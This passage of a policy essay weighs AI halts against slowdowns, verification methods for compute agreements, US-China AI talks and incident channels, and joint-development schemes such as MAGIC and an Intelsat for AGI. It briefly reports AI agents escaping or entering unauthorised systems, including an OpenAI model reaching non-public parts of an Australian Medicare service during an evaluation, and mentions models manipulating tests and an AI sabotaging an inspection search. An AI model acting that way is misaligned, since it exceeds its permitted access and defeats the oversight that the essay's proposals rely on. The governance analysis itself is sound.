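By the earlier count, which included only people alive today, a one-year delay was justified if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points, even if advanced AI would prevent every death. At that rate, a 20-year halt would have to cut the risk by about 15 points, and removing a 10% risk would justify a halt of only about 14 years. Counting future generations as well can justify a much longer halt, but a politician who has to explain it to voters with cancer may not want to rely on that argument.

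Plan A gives up less than a plan that stops AI from improving. *Introducing Plan A* predicts cures for cancer by 2035 and an annual payment to every citizen that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These figures are extremely speculative, and the proposal concedes that little of this matters if AI will produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s. Even if growth were far slower, a plan that lets AI keep improving would win support more easily than one that stops it.

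### Who controls the enforcers

MIRI's draft would give two governments a veto over every medium-sized training run worldwide and permission to bomb data centres. The Council is supposed to review each attack and penalise any that was unnecessary. But it acts by consensus, so the United States could block a ruling against an American strike. A government could also use the rules on research to harass scientists it disliked.

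Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a strong argument for some kind of restraint, but not for letting the two most powerful countries judge their own use of force. A panel drawn from other members could judge it instead, without weakening the limits on AI.

Under Plan A, each country would control its own companies while the others monitored it, with no single global regulator. Open research would make it harder for any government to keep the best AI for itself. But smaller countries would have little say, and *Introducing Plan A* describes them as observers who don't really vote. They would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but would have to trust the US and China to keep providing these.

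## Whether an agreement on AI could be verified

MIRI's draft and Plan A both assume that each government could catch the other cheating in time to respond. A government that learned of a secret project only when its rival announced a superintelligence would have gained nothing by keeping the agreement.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the payoffs. In the earlier worked example with risks of 5% and 10%, mutual restraint is worth 0.70 to each country and racing alone is worth 0.95. Suppose that exposing a cheat in time leads to an ordinary two-sided race, worth 0.54. Cheating is then the better choice unless the chance of timely exposure is above about 61%. With risks of 40% and 50%, cheating has no advantage even if nobody notices, but verification would still help each country feel sure enough of its rival to hold back.

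### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the work a country declares is genuine and follows the rules, and that the country isn't doing undeclared work, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A cheating government would look for the weakest check, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres is of little use if nobody can find the hidden ones.

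Even a mild slowdown needs most of this verification. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the example of a rule that makes a company wait before using a new model internally. To enforce it, an auditor has to know that the company isn't running the model on other chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The researchers think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but the technical layers need much more research first. The table compares the main methods, including some the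 researchers count only as supplements.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Where new AI chips go | Many older chips, and what any chip is doing | Sales and stocks | Partly |
| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Few | Yes, though power records need local help |
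| Inspections | Undeclared chips at a known site | Sites nobody suspects | Equipment and perhaps code | Yes, if governments allow them |
| Features inside chips | What a chip has run | Chips without the features | Models, code and data, unless encrypted | Some features exist, but not a treaty system |
| Devices beside chips | Whether activity matches what the operator declared | Hidden data centres | Traffic between chips | Laboratory tests |
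| Rerunning declared work | False declarations | Work on hidden chips | Models, code and data, unless the rerun is sealed off | Not at treaty scale |
| Embedded evaluators | What unreleased models can do | Projects outside the company | Most of a company's secrets | In a few companies |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Secret projects | Small, loyal teams | Potentially anything | Yes |

### Finding the chips

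New chips are the easier part to verify, since few companies can make them and only three make the fast memory they need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If a factory refused to cooperate, the parties could stop its production.

Chips that have already been sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. A treaty should do better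 than export controls that China never agreed to, but the owners of smuggled chips would have a reason not to declare them.

Satellites can observe a country without its permission, and they work well for finding large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks unusually large for the building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found all of those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a whole facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

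Electricity records have a similar limit. Only about 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, as do a great many ordinary businesses.

MIRI's draft sets an upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 100 H100s would reach in about four months on the draft's assumptions. Satellites would be almost useless for enforcing that limit because so few chips are hard to detect from space, but they could help to enforce a limit near today's frontier.

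Inspectors can settle a suspicion about a particular building if they can get in. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected member has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so governments may find it hard to use against a superpower even if they write it into an AI treaty.

### Checking what the chips are doing

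Chips could keep their own records of what they run, which Baker and colleagues consider the most transparent option. But each government would have to believe that nobody had tampered with the chips, and China has little reason to trust security features that an American company designed.

Both governments could examine devices placed beside the chips, and technicians could add some of these devices to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a cluster of chips and the outside world, without a monitor on every chip. Inspectors could compare this raw record with the operator's account.

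Electrical sensors have detected forbidden AI training in laboratory tests. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into an AI chip for 23.4 hours while it sat idle, trained models or ran finished ones. A program that had learned only what permitted work looks like flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When Kimpson mixed training with permitted work, the program caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds.

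The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with a separate monitor on each of 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though inspectors could presumably set aside alarms from isolated chips. A bigger problem is that the program needs a genuine sample of permitted work to learn from. If the sample is corrupt, the program can miss forbidden training without any sign of a problem. Because the test treated all training as forbidden, the result is more relevant to a halt than to a cap that allows some training.

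To check permitted training, inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work and see whether they got the same result. They would also check that the declared work added up to the total the sensors had measured. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning the sample on a separate cluster that both sides had secured, so that neither country's inspectors saw the other's models or data.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to verification. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

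That effort has barely begun. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) describes a workshop where engineers discussed building small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts. In July 2026 more than 1,200 AI workers, including senior executives at competing companies, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026).

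David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if the two countries signed a treaty to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let them switch the data centres back on. These tools would be worth having even if a crude agreement is already possible, because it would be very hard to win support for a treaty that turns off everyone's AI services.

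Verification could start with companies' own records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing, sort it by purpose and publish the totals every two weeks or so, with outside auditors checking them. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They admit that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

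If the error is six percentage points, a company that reports 20% might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. The same error would be much too large to verify a ban, because six percent of a million chips is 60,000, enough for a lot of forbidden training.

### Evaluators, whistleblowers and research

Amodei's plan for pacing starts with embedded evaluators, who can learn what an unreleased model can do and how much research it is doing. Satellites cannot show either of these. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where the US government has kept full-time inspectors at every American plant since 1978.

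Those inspectors have legal authority, whereas AI evaluators mostly depend on the company's goodwill, as METR did at Anthropic. Congress could give evaluators that authority over American companies, but Beijing would still have no reason to trust an American evaluator. American companies would suspect any Chinese evaluator of spying. Evaluators also can't inspect a laboratory they don't know about.

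Whistleblowers might reveal a secret AI project. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, though a programme's success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests a similar programme for secret AI projects, with asylum for the informant's family.

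If each person on a secret project has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 1,000 staff has a 63% chance of exposure that year. With 50 staff, the chance is 5%. People on the same project are likely to have similar loyalties and fears, so the figure for the large project is probably too high.

AI research is harder to detect than a big training run, and Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on it. About half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed no more computing power than eight H100s could supply. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so researchers who want to improve on the most advanced models still need a lot of chips to test them.

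Automating AI research makes an agreement harder to verify because an AI researcher is much easier to copy and hide than a human one. But it also makes monitoring easier, because people are likely to object less to inspectors reading everything an AI system writes than to inspectors reading a scientist's emails. Inspectors could also use AI to search a company's code for forbidden work and report only what it found, which would keep the rest of the code private. They would have to be sure that the AI was competent and not trying to sabotage the search.

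### The chance of exposing a secret project

Suppose satellites, chip records, whistleblowers and spies each have an independent 20% chance a year of exposing a secret project. The chance that all four miss it is 0.8⁴, or 41%, over one year and 0.8⁸, or 17%, over two. Four weak methods together therefore have an 83% chance of exposing the project within two years. If the other government needs six months to restart its own programme, only the first 18 months count, and the chance of exposing the project in time is 74%. Both figures are above the 61% needed to make cheating a bad bet.

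The table shows what happens to the 83% when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Chance of exposure before the project finishes |
|---|---|
| Four independent methods, 20% a year each, two-year project | 83% |
| Each method's chance is 35% against a careless government and 5% against a careful one | 65% |
| All four methods always succeed or fail together | 36% |
| Small project, 5% a year for each method | 34% |
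| Better algorithms, so the project takes eight months | 45% |
| Small project that takes eight months | 13% |

In the second row, the government is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each method still has an average chance of 20% of detecting the project, but a government that can hide a project from satellites is probably good at hiding it from spies too. The last two rows use the earlier estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. After one year, the same chips could do a two-year project in eight months. The percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because nobody can count undetected projects.

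A secret project would also matter only if it were large enough. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal. Plan A's supporters are not very worried about such sites. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with projects run openly.

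A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would hold about 0.5% of the world's leading chips. That small share would be a serious handicap if everyone else could keep making progress, but much less of one under a complete halt, when only the hidden cluster would be advancing. A halt therefore needs better detection than a slowdown does. Even Plan A would leave a fair amount of risk, because finding 98.5% of today's chips would leave about 300,000 missing, and its cap on capability would hold back open projects but not a secret one.

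### A pact that doesn't depend on trust

Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the United States and China could make a useful pact without trusting each other. They would only have to agree that neither benefits from losing control of AI or from an AI-enabled biological or cyber catastrophe, even if they disagreed about censorship, surveillance or military AI.

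Wagman proposes that the two countries choose warning signs in advance, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual increase in computing. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would slow or pause certain steps before anyone reached it. Wagman considers this more realistic than a permanent speed limit. Perfect verification is impossible, so the aim is to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the rational choice.

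A limit that takes effect only if warning signs appear is easier for governments to accept than an immediate cap, because they may never have to apply it. But most of the signs would appear inside companies, where a rival government has the least access, and people can disagree about what they mean. If Anthropic and METR can't easily agree on whether a model has crossed a warning threshold, two hostile governments will find it harder.

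Punishing cheating is difficult too. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering, publishes a list of countries that fail to follow them. Banks avoid those countries, which gives most governments a strong reason to comply. The pressure is weaker on a superpower. In 2016 the task force criticised the United States for letting people hide who owns a company. Congress passed a law to deal with this in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

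Friedman argues that no such system is free of trust. Each side has to trust the first declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who decide what counts as a violation. It also has to trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that many of the systems Plan A needs don't exist yet. These are good objections to the word "trustless", but an agreement that relies on some trust can still work if there are several different ways to detect a violation.

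Friedman's other objection is more serious. Monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule, but it can't give the country a reason to keep the agreement when its leaders or its prospects change. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a treaty on missile defence forbade it. The Soviet Union denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down. The treaty survived, partly because one unfinished radar could do little harm in the meantime. A secret AI project would probably be finished before a dispute that long was settled.

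### Compared with nuclear verification

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, assumes that a country needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, roughly the time it might take to turn it into a weapon. No comparable figure exists for AI, and any such figure would need revising every year as algorithms improved. Nuclear work can also leave radioactive traces that inspectors collect with cotton swabs, while a chip leaves no trace of what it has computed unless something records it.

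Even with these advantages, nuclear inspectors have missed a great deal. Before 1991 they regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre to check what Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in other buildings at the same site. Their agency later got more power to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that accepted the new rules.

AI has some advantages over nuclear weapons when it comes to verification. Fewer companies can make advanced chips than can build the parts for a uranium plant, and a suitably designed chip could keep a reliable record of everything it did, which plutonium can't. But checking how a company trained a model may involve seeing its most valuable secrets, whereas nuclear inspectors mostly don't need to see a bomb's design.

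Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* takes nuclear research as its model, including Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear explosions. Vela began in 1959, and its first satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the ban on most nuclear tests took effect. The ban covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground, because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections to verify a ban on underground tests.

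A first agreement on AI could cover the largest data centres and training runs, which governments have some chance of checking soon, and leave small-scale research for later. Countries might then put more effort into whatever the agreement left out. After a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before.

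## Competing on capabilities while cooperating on safety

Some forms of cooperation need much less verification than a limit on AI development does. If Washington warned Beijing that an American AI agent had escaped and was breaking into Chinese hospitals, Beijing could check by looking at its own hospitals' computers.

A middle position between dominance and mutual restraint is for rivals to keep racing to build the best AI while warning each other about accidents, sharing some safety methods and agreeing on rules for crises. The main argument for it is that the worst dangers cross borders. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) points out that someone in Dalian, Dallas or Delhi could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that Washington can work with China on such risks "without giving up on vigorous competition".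 Gewirtz and Sheehan doubt that either country is ready to slow down, but they think the two still have plenty to discuss.

### What the two governments have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI. At the time, the White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese statement listed AI alongside issues such as counter-narcotics (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

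On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which is still the most specific rule on AI they have jointly announced. It required nothing new of the United States, because its 2022 nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human "in the loop". It also doesn't cover AI in early-warning systems, which could mislead the human who makes the decision.

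Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. During the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would establish an AI safety protocol, and that the United States could hold AI talks with China because it was "in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). China's foreign ministry announced only that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's account proved more accurate, since the governments went on to hold a dialogue without establishing a protocol.

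On 20 September, at trade talks in New York, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two countries reached an agreement during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. A day later the Chinese government published almost the same text, but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

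The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use the term. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so both texts describe the same talks, which aren't limited to systems far more capable than people.

The dialogue has probably not yet met separately from other talks. Both texts call the November session the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently count an earlier one. That was probably the discussion of AI at the New York trade talks, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions in a single sentence. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but neither government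 appears to have called that a session of the dialogue, or to have announced a separate one by the end of the month.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition" and said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 20 November Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

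China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. It doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. The accounts don't contradict each other, because Xi may have agreed to more in private than China published. But a government can easily deny a promise it never published, so it is safer to assume that China has committed only to the general principle.

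The American version of the military rule is also unclear. Bessent first applied it to "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second version would let a drone choose its own targets once a human had started the operation. Even the first might change little, because it would have allowed the AI-assisted strikes on Iran, which averaged one every 86 seconds over a day, if an officer had approved each one. Neither government has explained how the rule will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

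| Meeting | What both governments say | What only American officials say | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – | Political commitment |
| Beijing, May 2026 | They will hold talks on AI | There will be a safety protocol | Talks agreed, no protocol |
| Washington, September 2026 | They will hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel | Both sides will call AI "super intelligence" | Planned, with no public rules for the channel |
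| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI safety is a shared concern | There should be minimum guardrails, and humans in military decisions | Undefined |

None of this is a treaty, and either government could abandon any of it without breaking a legal obligation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### When to send a warning

A warning channel is useful only if officials know when to use it. The two governments have not said what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

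The American proposal in New York covered incidents that count as national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That definition might exclude a case from June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. But if the same thing happened to a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing could easily take it for American espionage. A better rule would require an alert whenever one country's AI enters the other's computers without permission, however little damage it does.

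The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a model for AI alerts. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Later that year, governments wrote a binding convention that requires a state to report an accident promptly if radioactive material may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident. An AI alert could also include the addresses of the computers involved and instructions for blocking the agent.

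The Washington–Moscow hotline shows that such a warning can help in a crisis. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American planes flying towards the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war. But such a channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

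Governments may also hesitate to send a warning. According to the University of Technology Sydney commentary, whoever reports a failure is left worse off and may show attackers where to strike, while everyone else benefits. A company could have the same reason to hide an incident from its own government, so an international channel probably needs domestic laws that require companies to report incidents.

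A government could also abuse the channel by launching a cyberattack and then blaming a runaway AI. An alert would be much more believable if it came before the victim noticed the attack and included enough detail to stop it.

### Which safety research rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of rivals doing safety research together. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own side. It might also expose sensitive information or give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared code. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

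The United States could give China a procedure for testing AI agents safely. Engineers would check beforehand that every test problem has a solution, keep the records where the agents can't alter them, and stop the whole test if any agent contacts an outside computer. Such a procedure might have prevented or shortened the attack on Hugging Face. Sharing it would hardly make Chinese models more capable, and both countries would benefit if fewer agents escaped. American companies could describe the procedure in general terms without revealing the layout of their own test systems, which would be useful to a hacker, and neither country would have to let the other's engineers into its laboratories.

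A test of whether a model can break into protected computers is much riskier to share. It consists of realistic targets and a program that scores each attempt. A developer could use these to train a model to hack, by rewarding it whenever it succeeds. The targets might also reveal which weaknesses American agencies know about. The two countries could still compare how they run such tests, and what result should delay a model's release, without exchanging the targets. That would fit the agenda Bessent set out on 10 November, which includes comparing how each country reviews models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

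Many methods improve both safety and capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States should want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The earlier worked example supports this, within limits. Suppose a race has a 50% risk of catastrophe and even odds of winning, and American engineers have a technique that cuts the risk to 37.5% if the United States wins. The race is worth about 0.363 to the United States if it keeps the technique secret and 0.375 if it shares it, because sharing makes a Chinese win less likely to end in catastrophe.

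The benefit disappears if sharing raises China's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points, which a 2% more capable model might do in a close race. A government that considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe gains nothing by making that victory safer, so it would never share.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the idea but not the engineering in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would consider using something similar. The locks did not make bombs more powerful, and an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans as much as anyone.

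The engineering behind such locks proved harder to share. In the early 1990s China asked for help with them, and Washington refused because it feared revealing too much about the design of American weapons. Jeffrey Ding's study of these decisions, *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), argues that a general description is enough to pass on a simple safety technology, but that a complex one requires close contact between the two countries' scientists. AI safety methods also vary in complexity. A rule about when to stop a test fits on a page, but a method for training a model to be honest may depend on thousands of details about how a company builds its models.

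### Does it leave the race untouched?

Critics can fairly object that none of this slows anyone down. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The nuclear precedent also supports the objection, since the Soviet stockpile grew from about 3,300 warheads when McNaughton gave his speech to about 40,000 in 1986.

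But it is still better to make the race safer. Warnings can prevent a war that neither side wants, even if both keep building better AI. They do much less to reduce the risk that the winner loses control of a superintelligence, because by then a warning may be too late.

Supporters also hope that small agreements will lead to larger ones. MacCarthy suggests that the dialogue begin by sharing information about risks and how to reduce them, without expecting any agreement at that stage. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and on the test ban within two months, but both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, so the hotline may have had little to do with the ban. A hotline could even delay restraint if leaders thought it had dealt with the problem.

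The next meeting's agenda will give some evidence of which is happening. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to cover loss of control as well as pacing, but the White House seems wary of going that far. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the Washington summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

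### Could safer AI speed up the race?

A second objection is that safety research can make AI more useful, and so attract more money and effort. For example, researchers worried about safety helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model over 100 times larger that lacked this training. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which intensified the race.

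Safety research can also weaken the reason to hold back, since lower risks can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the worked example with risks of 40% and 50%, cutting both by just over a quarter does this. The research raises each country's payoff from 0.30 to about 0.38 if the two were going to race anyway, but it could prevent a deal worth 0.70 if they were about to agree on restraint.

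Neither government is close to such a deal, so sharing safety methods probably does more good than harm for now. Research on verification avoids the problem, because it makes restraint easier to check without making a race safer. Bessent did not include it in the topics he listed for the dialogue in November.

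## Proposals for joint development

Countries that share safety research still build their own AI, and one of them can still win the race to superintelligence. If rivals developed it jointly and shared control of it, none could use it to dominate the others, so they would have no reason to race. Researchers from several countries could work on the safety of the same models without pressure to beat a competitor. Each government would also have its own engineers on the project, so it would not have to guess how close superintelligence was.

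These benefits depend on who belongs to the project and what happens outside it. A member with few votes might still fear defeat, by its partners rather than its rivals. Engineers in a shared laboratory also can't see a secret laboratory elsewhere, so a joint project needs most of the verification that a halt does.

### Three designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the strictest design. Their consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train AI with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty later set the same limit, so MAGIC is roughly a global halt with one exempt laboratory. The consortium would first build provably safe models about as capable as existing ones, and more capable ones only if that worked. *Taking control* (2023), which also argues for MAGIC, notes that the limit on everyone else would let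 the consortium avoid a race.

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for an open research centre. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. Openness suits particle physics, but some AI research would help people build weapons. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from early 2025, therefore proposes a centre with only part of CERN's openness. Universities and companies across Europe would do the less sensitive research, and in-house teams would do the rest under tight security. The centre would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years, mostly for data centres.

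Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a model for a project with one dominant member. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set it up in 1964. Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it expected to use the system. The United States had 60.1%, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%. For important decisions, the United States needed another 12.5%, so some European countries had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock on budgets, launches and a few other matters, it needed only another 8.5%, so Europe alone could delay these decisions but not block them.

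William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell this history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They argue that Intelsat left both the United States and its allies better off than if the United States had acted alone, but they leave open whether a joint AGI project is desirable. MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) tentatively argues that it is, and includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI".

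| | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that signs, perhaps led by the United States and China | EU and neighbouring states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada, with partial membership for others | The United States and eight allies as founders, with others free to buy in |
| Voting | No rule proposed | Supermajorities of all full members and of founders for strategic decisions | 52% for the United States, with extra hurdles for major decisions |
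| Security | An isolated site in a neutral country such as Singapore | Open and secure tracks | Encrypted models split among the founders, and kill switches |
| Results | Members share the benefits | Open release of safer models, licences for riskier ones | The project owns the models and investors share the profits |
| Private laboratories | No training above the limit | Free to compete or take part | Build AI for the project under contract, and need its approval for the largest training runs of their own |

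MacAskill's voting rules would let the United States make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. China could join later, but it could not block any decision by itself. Even if it bought every share on offer to later members and received its part of the shares reserved for countries in good standing, it would have only about 24% of the votes.

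Only MAGIC treats China as a possible co-leader. The CERN for AI would limit full membership to trusted countries and might require them to respect democracy and human rights, so China would be very unlikely to qualify. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make it easier for China to join, but would cut off AI-related trade with any country that kept training frontier models without permission. China would then face a choice close to the one in the entente strategy, between accepting a minority share and being excluded.

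The original Intelsat also served American aims in the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. China is only about eight months behind in AI, so an AI project that excluded it would have a much stronger rival than Intelsat did.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. This would make inspection simpler, because any national enrichment plant would break the rules and inspectors would not have to work out why a country was enriching uranium. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs, and they would probably have months to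 respond before that country had a bomb.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock, but only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and agree on controls afterwards.

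The Soviet Union had good reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. It would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". The United States and its friends also had a majority in the United Nations, and without a veto the Soviet Union could not have stopped them from punishing it. But Stalin badly wanted a bomb of his own, so he might have rejected fairer terms too.

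The American offer was not wholehearted either. President Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world couldn't arm against it. The same month, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) quotes a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that it can be "tenuous and cynical". The talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

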